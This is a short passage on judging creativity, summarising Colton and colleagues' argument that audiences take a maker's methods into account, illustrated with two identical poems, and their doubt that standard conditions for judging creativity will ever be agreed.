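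This doesn't mean that the audience should see only the work. Colton and colleagues argue that people take the maker's methods into account when they judge the result. An audience that knew how each of the two identical poems was made might therefore call one maker creative and not the other. To decide whether that judgement or one based on the poems alone was correct, we would need standard conditions for judging creativity, like the normal daylight in which we check a colour. Colton and colleagues doubt that people will ever agree on such conditions for creativity, and think that arguing about it is good for society.
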